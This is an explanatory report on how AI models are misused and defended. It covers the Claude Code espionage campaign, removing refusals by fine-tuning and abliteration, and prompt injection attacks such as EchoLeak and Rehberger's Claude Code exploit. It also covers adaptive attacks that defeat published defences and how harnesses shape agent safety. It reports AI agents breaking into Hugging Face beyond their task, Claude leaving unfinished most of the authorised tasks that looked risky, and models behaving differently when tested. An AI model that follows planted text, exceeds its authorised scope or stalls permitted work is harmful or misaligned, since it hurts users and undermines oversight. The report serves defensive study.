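Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes attackers who got past Claude's trained refusals and used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to break into other organisations' networks. Anthropic later found them by watching accounts. SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025) puts the number of targets at about 30, in technology, finance, chemical manufacturing and government. Anthropic attributed the campaign with "high confidence" to a Chinese state-sponsored group and estimated that the agent did 80 to 90 per cent of the work.

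Anthropic trains Claude to refuse to help with attacks of this sort. *Chinese state-sponsored hackers exploit Anthropic's Claude AI* (2026) describes how the attackers divided the operation into small tasks that looked innocuous individually and posed as security staff carrying out defensive tests. Security firms routinely run such tests, following much the same steps as an intruder but with the client's consent. Claude had only the attackers' word that they had this consent. As in the phishing example, the user was dishonest, but here the agent carried out the steps as well as writing the text.

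A model decides whether to refuse based on one context at a time, while an investigator can review everything an account has done over days or weeks. The attackers' sustained activity eventually led Anthropic to detect the campaign in mid-September 2025, and within ten days the company had banned accounts and notified victims and the authorities. By then the attackers had succeeded against a small number of their targets. Bans could stop them from using Claude, but they would still have any data or passwords they had already copied.

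Anthropic could find the pattern only because it hosted the model, so the requests crossed its servers. It could see much less of what the attackers did on their own machines or with other companies' models. The case can't show how often monitoring works. Anthropic is the source for nearly all the facts, and a campaign its investigators never noticed would not appear in any report.

Anthropic improved its detection systems afterwards but has had to keep issuing bans. It published another misuse report in September 2026. Malpedia, a catalogue of malicious software and the groups behind it, indexes that report under 37 group labels and the 2025 espionage report under one.

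### Influence over a model the developer cannot reach

Developers have almost as little control over some hosted models as over downloaded ones. Claude Gov, a set of models that Anthropic makes for national security agencies, runs on platforms operated by Anthropic's partners. One safeguard records a risk score for each prompt, but it can't block anything, and Anthropic can't see the scores or read the military's prompts. Anthropic's usage policy is a contract, and the company has no technical means to enforce it.

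The US Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense) nevertheless came to see Anthropic's influence over Claude as a danger. The contract barred using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In early 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses", and Anthropic refused. On 3 March he designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws, which meant excluding its products from military systems on security grounds.

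The government's case rested on a four-page memorandum by Under Secretary Emil Michael. He wrote that Anthropic might "attempt to disable" Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the model could contain hidden biases or backdoors. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that he also cited Anthropic's ability to change the guardrails and weights, and an executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad. Before the designation, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the department that the company didn't object to that use.

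In its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), Anthropic replied that it could influence the models "only prior to operational deployment". After deployment, the company wrote, it has no access to the models and can't run any classifier or monitor on them. The government tests each version before using it.

The two designations went to different courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin accepted Anthropic's account of the technology and struck down one designation on 27 August 2026, partly because it was unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. The evidence about access came from Anthropic's staff, but the government didn't rebut it. By then the government had dropped its main claim about backdoor access and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. It relied instead on a lack of trust in the company.

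The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Writing for the majority, Judge Gregory Katsas found a risk even without a remote off switch, because Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour by training each new version and the military would need those versions, since it "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber." The majority read the law to cover anyone who might manipulate a product so that it fails to work, whatever the motive. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations.

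Anthropic's lawyers and the majority were largely describing different things. The lawyers meant the installed copy, whose weights don't change until someone replaces them. The majority meant future copies, and a customer that wants better models does depend on whoever trains them.

An installed copy can also refuse its owner's requests without any outside interference, because the refusals that the developer trained into it remain in the weights. The CDC encountered some refusals from Claude, and in tests by Yang and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 left unfinished most of the authorised tasks that looked risky. Another developer's model could fail the military in the same way. Testing each version before installing it should catch some of these failures, and Lin observed that the government's record didn't explain why testing would be inadequate. One possible reason is that some models behave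 differently when they detect a test, but that would apply to every developer.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented on the meaning of the law. Because the law lists "manipulate" alongside words such as "sabotage", she read it as covering subversive and deceptive acts. On that reading, a supplier that openly states and enforces limits on its product is not committing such acts, even if it trains every future version. According to Bot Mutiny, she also warned that Anthropic's replacement would also have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

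Commentators are similarly divided. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, criticises Lin's decision for giving too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a supplier of critical AI reserves control over lawful uses. Thayer also filed a brief supporting the government in the Washington case.

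On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the designation stands in the meantime. Anthropic argued in its petition that the majority gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would grant it, because the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

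### When anyone can download the weights

The Chinese developer Moonshot released the 1.4 terabytes of weights for its model Kimi K3 in July 2026. Forkast points out that people can copy them and run them on machines with no network connection. *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* notes that the release came with a restrictive licence. Like the usage policy for Claude Gov, the licence has legal force but can't stop a tool call.

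| Lever | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov in military systems | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New version | Anthropic can replace the model on its service | Anthropic can supply one; the military tests it first | Developer can publish one; old copies still work |
| Classifiers | Can detect and sometimes block harmful activity | Record scores that Anthropic can't see; can't block | Only if the person running the model adds them |
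| Bans and rate limits | Anthropic can impose them | Anthropic can't see the prompts that would justify them | None on private copies |
| Withdrawal | Anthropic can stop serving the model | Anthropic can't shut down an installed copy | Developer can't recall downloaded copies |

Moonshot can still ban people from its hosted version of Kimi, but they can switch to a private copy. The UK's AISI warns that the growing hacking ability of open models creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. AISI earlier estimated that open models were four to seven months behind the leading closed ones. The safeguards on a hosted model may therefore delay misuse of a dangerous ability by only a few months, until an open model has the same ability without those safeguards.

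Anyone who holds the weights can also change them. Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, can remove refusals cheaply. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to remove most of the refusals of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a hosted model, with ten training examples, for less than 20 cents. They also found that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data could weaken refusals by accident. A developer that hosts its model can respond by screening the training data or deleting the altered model. With open weights, someone can fine-tune the model without anyone else knowing.

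Plaut's experiment gives little evidence that safety training would survive a deliberate attempt to remove it. The agents kept most of their safety gains through later training, but that training was meant to make them more helpful, and nobody was trying to remove the gains.

A quicker method needs no training examples. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) examined 13 open chat models and found that refusal in each largely depended on one pattern of internal activity. Suppressing that pattern stopped most refusals with little effect on the model's other abilities. Hobbyists call this "abliteration" and have applied it to many released models. One result is *Kimi K3 Abliterated*, a modified copy of Moonshot's model, whose makers report removing more than 98 per cent of the "safeguard signal" they had identified in the weights they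 targeted. That figure describes the edit to the weights, so it doesn't mean that refusals fell by 98 per cent.

The effect on actions is clearer in the tests by Yang and colleagues, where the uncensored Qwen model acted unsafely far more often than the original.

### Leaving the knowledge out

A refusal is easy to remove because the model can still do what it was trained to refuse. A developer that plans to publish its weights can instead remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it. Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. This cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026).

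The previous model had scored 33 per cent on the same test. Without the removal, the new one would have gained 57.5 points, and removing the attack material reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. The reduction was probably so small because much of hacking is programming, reading other people's code and working out why a system misbehaves, and Moonshot wanted the model to be good at all of that. The model's general ability doesn't seem to have suffered much. Sebastian Raschka reports in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that by early December it led the open-weight models on an index kept by the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

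The score of 81 per cent is for the model as Moonshot trained it, but people who download the weights can train the missing material back in. A safeguard's tamper resistance is how well it withstands such changes. To measure it, somebody has to attempt the retraining and record how much work it takes, because the two hacking scores don't include that information.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tried this for biology in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data from which they had filtered text relevant to biological weapons. The filtered models knew much less about the subject and did about as well on everything else. To simulate an attack, the researchers then trained the filtered models on the kind of text they had removed. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps of this training, on 300 million tokens (a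 token is a word or part of one). That was more than ten times as much as the safeguards other researchers had added after training could withstand.

These were small models, and a well-funded attacker could train for longer. The result may not carry over to hacking, where less of the ability depends on material that is practical to filter out. Even so, filtering gives the developer of an open-weight model protection that trained refusals don't, because an attacker has to find the missing text and pay to train the model on it.

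*Deep Ignorance* also found that the filter can be bypassed without changing the weights. The filtered models could use the missing information when the researchers placed it in the context. A chatbot's user would have to find that information and paste it in, but an agent with a search tool can look it up itself.

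## Prompt injection and chains of tool calls

When an agent looks something up, everything else on the same page goes into its context too. The planted line about account C reached the office agent this way, inside the invoice the employee had asked it to find.

### Why instructions and data look alike

Conventional software can keep instructions and data apart. A well-written program that looks up a customer in a database sends the command and the customer's name separately, so the database treats a name that looks like a command as a name. Programmers adopted this practice to stop SQL injection, the attack that prompt injection is named after.

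A language model receives commands and data through the same channel. The harness joins the standing instructions, the employee's request and the invoice into one sequence of tokens, c, and the model computes π_θ(·|c) from the whole sequence. Markers, which are also tokens, show whether each part came from the deployer, the user or a tool. Training makes the model more likely to follow text after some markers than after others, but nothing in the computation enforces that ranking, and any token in c can shift the probability of any action.

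Attackers can also imitate the trusted parts of the model's context. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) sorted the attacks from a public competition into 27 strategies. The most successful was to write text that looked like the model's own reasoning, as if the model had already decided to take the harmful step. Invented formatting and fake user messages also worked well. A harness can remove genuine markers from an email before the model reads it, but it can't remove every sentence that sounds like an instruction from the deployer.

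An agent that ignored everything that arrives through tools would be useless. The employee wants it to pay the amount on the invoice, and a programmer may ask an agent to install a project by following the project's own instructions. How much text from tools should influence the agent depends on what the user meant. The context often contains good evidence of what the user meant, such as account C appearing only in an email, but the attacker has written part of the context and can add false evidence.

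### How permitted steps add up to a theft

Sending €1,840 to account C takes one wrong tool call, but stealing information usually takes several. Suppose the invoice email also describes sending the company's recent payment records as a normal part of paying the bill. The employee asks the agent to pay the invoice, as before.

| Turn | Tool call | When the same call is routine | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
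| 1 | Search the accounts mailbox | Whenever the employee asks about an invoice | The planted passage enters the context |
| 2 | Open the payment records | When the employee asks what the company spent last quarter | Private data enters the context |
| 3 | Send an email to an outside address | When the agent confirms a payment to a supplier | The private data leaves the company |
| 4 | Pay €1,840 to account B | When the invoice is due | The employee sees a finished task |

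The agent's permissions allow all four calls, so a check that tests each call separately, and only for whether this login may use this tool, approves every one. The company's real rule is that nothing from the payment records may reach an outsider. Whether the agent has broken that rule depends on what it read at turn 2 and where it wrote at turn 3. A filter on outgoing mail might recognise an account number but miss a summary of the same records in ordinary prose.

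The company could break this chain by taking away the agent's access to the records or its ability to email outsiders, but either change would also prevent some useful work. Designs that separate trusted from untrusted text try to avoid that choice.

The employee may never find out about the attack. For most attacks in the competition, Dziemian and colleagues counted a success only if the agent's final reply also hid what had happened. In one scenario, a user asks for a list of urgent emails. A planted instruction makes the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the list, so the user sees nothing unusual and misses the deadline.

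### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their company's emails, documents and chats. In June 2025 Aim Labs, the research team of the security firm Aim Security, published an attack it called EchoLeak, which could extract data from Copilot without the victim clicking on anything.

The attack began with an email to an employee. It read like advice to a human and didn't mention AI, and Microsoft's classifier for injected instructions let it through. Nothing happened until the employee asked Copilot about a related subject. Copilot's search system then put the email into the context along with internal documents.

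The planted text led Copilot to choose sensitive material from that context and write it into the web address of an image. Copilot normally removed links to outside sites, but its filter missed a less common link format. The employee's browser then tried to load the image, which sent the full address, including the stolen data, to a server. Microsoft had restricted images to approved domains, but one of those domains hosted a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch an outside address on request, and that service passed the data to the attacker.

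The model followed planted text, and neither the link filter nor the list of approved domains stopped the data from getting out. Sending the data didn't take a tool call, because the browser did it while displaying the answer. Copilot ran on models from OpenAI, but Microsoft had built the classifier, the filter and the list. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers before Aim Labs published, so customers had nothing to install. It said that no customers had been affected.

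### An attack with no instruction in it

In August 2026 the security researcher Johann Rehberger published an attack on Claude Code, and *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes the attack chain. Claude Code has an auto mode, in which an automatic safety check replaces most requests for the user's approval. An outside firm had tested it for Anthropic, running each of 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times, and reported an attack success rate of 0.00 per cent.

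Rehberger built a website that looked like a small archive of notebook records and asked the agent to summarise the page. The server blocked the agent's normal way of fetching pages, so the agent tried again with a command-line tool. That request led to a compressed folder, which the agent downloaded and unpacked. The agent refused to run an unknown program inside and wrote its own short script to read the records. But it ran the script inside the downloaded folder, where Rehberger had placed a file with the same name as a standard software component. The script loaded Rehberger's file instead of the real one, and his code ran on the machine.

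The attack succeeded in roughly 60 to 80 per cent of a small number of attempts. In Rehberger's words, "An attack does not tell the model what to do." Under a strict definition it isn't a prompt injection, since the agent never obeyed a planted instruction. Training a model to ignore such instructions would therefore not have helped much. The agent also showed good judgement about the unknown program. The failure occurred between a tool call and its effect, because the harness let a harmless script load code from a folder whose contents came from a stranger. Anthropic makes the harness as well as the model, so it was also responsible for fixing this failure.

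*AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026. Their targets included Claude's browser extension, and one attack poisoned an agent's memory. Text saved to memory can influence a later session, after the page it came from is closed.

Injected text can also come from legitimate companies. As part of its measures against abuse, Alibaba Cloud had been using prompts to ask AI agents for local data and their operating instructions. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that the company has promised to stop.

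### Training a model to ignore planted instructions

In 2024, OpenAI researchers proposed an "instruction hierarchy" that ranks the sources of text in a context, with the deployer's standing instructions first, the user's request second and tool results last. They trained a model on examples in which the sources conflicted, favouring responses that followed the higher-ranked source. An agent trained this way should pay account B because the employee's request outranks the email.

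SecAlign, a method from 2024, uses preference training. Each training example has a context c with a planted instruction and two possible responses. One, y⁺, does what the user asked, and the other, y⁻, obeys the planted instruction. Training adjusts the weights θ to make this quantity small:

L(θ) = −log σ( β [ log(π_θ(y⁺|c) / π_ref(y⁺|c)) − log(π_θ(y⁻|c) / π_ref(y⁻|c)) ] )

π_ref is the model before this training, σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the training pushes. L falls when the good response becomes more likely than it was under π_ref and the bad one becomes less likely. In the invoice example, y⁺ is the response that pays B and y⁻ is the one that pays C.

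Developers minimise the average of L over a collection of examples. An attacker looks for one text x that makes π_θ(pay C|c with x inserted) as large as possible. A low average over known attacks gives little assurance that this maximum is small, because the attacker can search outside the collection.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) carried out such searches in *The Attacker Moves Second*. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences, some against prompt injection and some against users who try to get around a model's refusals. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences. The team used adaptive attacks, which the attacker adjusts to each defence. The automated versions generated candidate texts, scored the results and used the promising ones to write the next batch. The team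 also ran a contest in which more than 500 people attacked by hand.

Meta SecAlign, an open model trained with the SecAlign method, let through 2 per cent of the fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated office tasks. The adaptive search raised that to 96 per cent. StruQ, an earlier method that trains a model to treat a marked section of its input as data, failed in every case tested, often because the attack text imitated a message from the system. Two defences rely on wording alone. One puts markers in the context to separate trusted text from the rest, and the other repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. The success rate of attacks against them rose from as little as 1 per cent to more than 95 per cent.

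Separate detectors did only a little better. Three of the four let through more than 90 per cent of adaptive attacks, and the fourth let through 71 per cent. One text that got past a detector presented deleting a file as a step required by company policy. It didn't tell the model to ignore anything, and a detector strict enough to catch it would also block many real office emails. Nasr and colleagues still recommend detectors as one layer of defence, because they stop careless attackers and take few resources to run.

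The attackers in Nasr and colleagues' tests had large computing budgets, and in some tests they saw the detector's confidence score after each attempt. Someone attacking an agent through an emailed invoice wouldn't see that score, so the success rates don't predict how often real attacks work. They show that the original tests measured resistance to old attacks, and that the training generalised poorly to new ones. On a subset of tasks used to compare human and automated attacks, the human contestants together beat every defence, while the automated search succeeded 69 per cent of the time.

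Collecting more attacks for training doesn't necessarily help. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports research in which agents trained on more attacks became easier to hijack, and warns that a large collection may contain the same attack many times. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, one person submitted 63 nearly identical successful attacks, all built from a template that described the model as being inside a simulation with a control panel. These attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

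Labelling text by its source during training also has problems. Li and Zhao point to a defence that gave untrusted text its own role. Somebody had to identify the hostile content beforehand, and in use the defended model did worse than the undefended one.

Research on image recognition suggests a more promising approach, in which the developer generates new attacks against the model throughout training and trains it on them. This brings the average loss in the training objective closer to the loss under the worst attack. Nasr and colleagues note that this is the only kind of attack-based training that has made image models meaningfully robust, and only against the kinds of attack used in training. Planted text can take far more forms than small changes to a picture, so the same robustness is harder to achieve for agents.

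### Attack success rates in 2026

In Dziemian and colleagues' competition, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models in three weeks and succeeded 8,648 times. Attack success rates ranged from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Overall, attacks succeeded 4.8 per cent of the time against agents that called tools such as email and shopping services, compared with 3.1 per cent against agents operating a screen and 2.5 per cent against coding agents.

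These rates average attempts by beginners and experts, including many failed experiments, but participants eventually attacked Gemini 2.5 Pro successfully in all 37 scenarios in the final results, and Claude Opus 4.5 in 13. Successes also rose roughly in proportion to attempts for every model, so the participants weren't running out of ideas. However, they could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which tool call they had to cause, advantages a real attacker usually lacks. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper limit for attacks that have only one turn to succeed.

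Gray Swan, which ran the competition, has repeated it through 2026 and turned the best attacks into a benchmark. Anthropic reports results from the benchmark in its system cards, the documents that accompany new models. In July, it reported that an attacker had a 5.5 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 15 attempts against Claude Opus 4.8, and a 2.0 per cent chance against its successor, Opus 5. The figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 20.0 per cent. The Claude models ran without additional safeguards, while Gray Swan tested the other companies' models as released to the public, with any safeguards they include.

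By September Gray Swan had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks. Anthropic reports a rate of 4.8 per cent for Opus 5 on the new version, more than double its July figure. Claude Fable 5.1, released that month, had the lowest rates, at 0.1 per cent for one attempt and 1.0 per cent within 15. The best model from another company, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had a rate of 9.2 per cent within 15 attempts, and most of the others were between 24 and 53 per cent.

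Anthropic also publishes test results for particular settings. The table gives the share of all attempts that succeeded with extended reasoning on. The safeguards are "probes", which inspect tool results for planted instructions. In the browser tests, auto mode adds a classifier that can block the agent's own tool calls.

| Model and date of report | Setting | Attempts per scenario | Without these safeguards | With them |
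|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, July | Browser | 10 | 31.5% | 0.08% |
| Opus 5, July | Browser | 10 | 3.70% | 0% |
| Fable 5.1, September | Browser | 10 | 2.64% | 0% |
| Opus 4.8, July | Operating a screen | 200 | 7.14% | 5.11% |
| Fable 5.1, September | Operating a screen | 200 | 0.07% | 0.07% |
| Opus 4.8, July | Coding | 200 | 7.03% | 2.09% |
| Opus 5, July | Coding | 200 | 0.56% | 0.18% |
| Opus 5, September | Coding, stronger attacker | 200 | 90.93% | 18.21% |
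| Fable 5.1, September | Coding, stronger attacker | 200 | 56.87% | 12.80% |

Between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, the success rate of browser attacks without safeguards fell by almost nine-tenths on the same 129 scenarios. This improvement in the model itself is evidence against the view that training can't teach resistance. Auto mode stopped the remaining attacks.

The coding results are much less reassuring. Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, learns from earlier attempts. For the September report, Gray Swan trained a new version for longer and on more varied attacks, and it successfully attacked Opus 5 in all 40 scenarios. Anthropic describes this as a stress test under very permissive conditions, because the attacker had trained on the same 40 scenarios and had 200 attempts at each. Real attackers rarely know the deployment so well, and repeated attempts may get them detected. Even so, the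 published attack success rate for Opus 5 in coding had been about half a per cent two months earlier.

One of Anthropic's safeguards made Fable 5.1 easier to attack. When a classifier suspects that a request involves hacking, the service passes it to the older Opus 4.8. Coding tasks often trigger the classifier, and in the test with the stronger attacker Opus 4.8 answered about 64 per cent of the requests. Every successful attack came through those answers and none through the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself, although the classifier may have sent the most dangerous attacks to Opus 4.8. In the browser tests, the service switched to Opus 4.8 in 11 per cent of attempts, but 20 of the 29 successful attacks worked on that model. The switch made no measurable difference on Gray Swan's fixed benchmark.

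The zeros for browser agents are also limited evidence, because Anthropic's testers wrote those attacks against Opus 4.7 and reused them on later models without adapting them to Opus 5, Fable 5.1 or auto mode. The earlier 0.00 per cent for auto mode in Claude Code came from 720 runs, and Rehberger then found an attack that usually worked.

Planted emails have succeeded more often in other tests, although their success rates also depend on the harness. *CLAWSAFETY* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured attack success rates against Claude Sonnet 4.6 of 45 per cent in one harness and 62.5 per cent in another. On *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark that covers many older and smaller models, an average of 19.6 per cent of attacks succeeded. Attacks also interfered with ordinary work. GPT-4o-mini completed 77.5 per cent of its tasks without an attack and 62.6 per cent with one.

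Other developers publish less than Anthropic. In June 2026, VentureBeat found that Anthropic reported injection rates for four settings. OpenAI reported them for one, using known attacks and a single score, and Google had published none for its Gemini 3 models. OpenAI later added results for GPT-5.6. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), the model rarely failed when attacks came through the chat but failed more often when they came through tools and outside content. An office agent is exposed to attacks through tools whenever it opens an email.

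### When the attacker can keep trying

The success rate for a single attempt is a poor measure of the risk from an attacker who can make many. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a strong attack on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time on the first attempt, 33.6 per cent within ten attempts and 63 per cent within a hundred. VentureBeat reports a similar rise for Claude Opus 4.6 operating a screen, from 17.8 per cent on one attempt to 78.6 per cent by the 200th. With safeguards on, the rate still reached 57.1 per cent. In a restricted coding environment, the same model withstood all 200 attempts.

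Attacks on newer models start from a much lower success rate. But an attacker can send the same email to thousands of companies instead of repeatedly trying one. If the single-attempt rates in Anthropic's July report held in practice, a thousand copies would succeed about twice against agents running Opus 5 and about 31 times against agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. In reality, the copies would tend to succeed or fail together because they carry the same text, which makes a campaign less predictable for the attacker and a successful one more damaging.

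Attackers can also develop attacks on a strong model and then use them against a weaker one. Dziemian and colleagues took 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 and tried them on each of the other models, where they succeeded 44 to 81 per cent of the time, depending on the model. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model, worked on Opus 4.5. A deployer that picks a cheaper model may therefore face attacks developed against a stronger one.

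The Decoder called the browser results for Opus 5 a big deal, partly because OpenAI had conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. Attackers are also automating their work. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) used groups of AI agents to develop attacks on four versions of Gemini and several open-weight models, and the strongest configurations succeeded against even the most robust model. The researchers had switched off the protections outside the Gemini models, so the result applies to the weights, not to Google's products.

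Tests of complete products are rarer. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan and several AI developers are offering prizes for injections that work against production agents running in the harnesses that customers use.

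## How the software around a model changes what it does

People run the same model in many harnesses, and the agent's behaviour can differ between them even though the weights are the same. If the company moves its office agent to a new harness, the agent may get different standing instructions, a different payment tool and a different rule about when to ask for approval. Researchers measure the effect of the harness by running the same weights on the same tasks in each one and comparing the results.

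### The parts of a harness

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) counts building the context, running tools, parsing the model's output, retrying, summarising and stopping as harness decisions. The table shows how such decisions could affect the office agent.

| Part | What it changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt (the standing instructions) | The context | A line tells the agent to pay only accounts that the employee names |
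| Tools and their descriptions | The context and the available actions | The payment tool accepts any account, or only suppliers on a list |
| Memory and summaries | The context | A summary keeps account C's number and drops the fact that it came from an email |
| Sub-agents | How much of the context each run of the model sees | One run reads the mailbox, and another makes the payment |
| Retries | How often the model gets to propose an action | The harness asks again after the model declines |
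| Stopping rule | The number of turns | The loop ends after ten turns, or continues until a payment goes through |
| Approval steps | Which proposed actions take effect | The employee confirms every new payee |

An attack can also persist in several of these parts after the agent first reads the harmful text. *HarnessSafe* (2026) tests for this in memory, saved instructions, tools, sub-agents and summaries.

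A harness affects the outcome at two points, before the model proposes an action and after. Both appear in an extended version of the earlier sum. For any state s′ other than the present one,

P(s′) = Σ g(a) π_θ(a|c), summed over every action a for which E(s, a, permissions) = s′

where g(a) is the probability that the harness carries out action a once the model has proposed it. Removing the payment tool makes g zero for every payment. An approval step that catches nine wrong payments in ten makes g equal to 0.1 for those payments. The system prompt, memory and summaries work through c instead. The developer's training shaped π_θ, but whoever writes the harness chooses g and much of c.

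Retries can undermine a refusal. Suppose the model declines a doubtful payment nine times in ten, and the harness treats each refusal as an error and asks up to five times in total. If the responses are independent, the model will propose the payment at least once with probability 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent. In practice they may not be independent, as the repeated refusals in *The Autonomy Tax* suggest.

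Splitting a task among sub-agents, which are separate runs of a model that each handle one part, can lose information from the original task. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models on four safety benchmarks, both directly and in three harnesses, and scored 60,112 answers. A simple tool loop and a harness in which a second run criticised the first each lowered the share of safe answers by 0.8 percentage points. The third harness split each question among sub-agents and combined their answers, which lowered the share by 7.3 points. Most of the questions were multiple choice, and the splitting step usually dropped the answer options, so the sub-agents were given a different question from the one in the benchmark.

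That average also hid large changes in opposite directions. On questions about whether a model goes along with the user's opinions, splitting lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. Gringras scored text answers, not actions, but an office agent could lose information in the same way. If a sub-agent receives only the instruction to pay account C, its input doesn't show that the account number came from an email.

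### OpenAI's hundredfold reduction

OpenAI has reported the largest effect of a harness on safety. After its research agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, the company built a test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure outside its task. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), this tendency "can drop over 100x" when the model runs with the production ChatGPT harness and system prompt.

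OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* calls the experiments preliminary. Their baseline was the lighter, more generic system prompts that the company uses to evaluate research models. One passage credits the ChatGPT harness, and another credits the harness of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, whose system prompts encourage the model to stay within bounds.

A hundredfold reduction could mean a fall from 50 per cent to 0.5 per cent, or from 5 per cent to 0.05 per cent. OpenAI gives the ratio without the underlying rates, the number of runs or the name of the model, and "can drop" suggests that a hundredfold was the best case. The harness and the system prompt also changed together. If the prompt caused most of the reduction, a customer who writes a different prompt would lose most of the benefit.

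Codex also has an optional approval step called auto-review. A second model checks tool calls that need elevated permissions, then blocks the risky ones or asks the user. When OpenAI ran auto-review on records from the incident, it flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested.

OpenAI acknowledges that it had not applied its production prompts, harnesses or classifiers during the evaluation that led to the break-in. The company held the model's weights and had written a safer harness, but the harness could not help because the evaluation ran without it.

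A developer can also reduce this behaviour by changing the weights. In a related test, GPT-5.6 Sol without production safeguards went beyond its authorised target 48 per cent of the time, and its successor GPT-6 Astra never did, according to OpenAI. OpenAI warns in Astra's system card that a model's awareness of being tested limits what such results show. It also calls model alignment "the primary lever" against misaligned behaviour there, and monitoring an additional layer. One reason to put alignment first is that customers use the new weights in any harness, while the ChatGPT harness comes only with ChatGPT.

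### The same attacks in different harnesses

Outside researchers have run the same attacks on one model in several harnesses. Wei and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 in OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people run on their own machines; NemoClaw, NVIDIA's sandboxed version of OpenClaw; and Nanobot, a lightweight alternative. Their 120 scenarios are office conversations of up to 64 turns, with the attacker's text in an instruction file, an email or a web page. Attacks succeeded 40.0 per cent of the time in OpenClaw, 45.8 per cent in NemoClaw and 48.6 per cent in Nanobot.

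These differences are weak evidence. If the results for each harness were independent samples of 120 cases, the standard error of the difference between OpenClaw and Nanobot would be about 6.4 points, so chance alone could easily produce a gap of 8.6 points. Still, NemoClaw did no better than OpenClaw, even though it adds limits on network and file access. The scoring may explain this, because an attack counted as successful if, for example, the attacker's text ended up in a draft email, and limits on network access don't prevent that.

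In *HarnessRisk*, Bai, Duan and colleagues (2026) found much larger differences. Each of their 128 cases pairs a legitimate task with a harmful instruction planted in something the agent reads, such as a setup guide or a stored note. They ran every case three times for each combination of model and harness. The table gives attack success rates for the four models they tested in all three harnesses.

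| Model | OpenClaw | Hermes | Nanobot |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 54.7% | 23.8% | 12.6% |
| MiniMax M3 | 31.2% | 14.8% | 26.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 54.0% | 65.4% | 37.3% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 80.9% | 65.6% | 55.2% |

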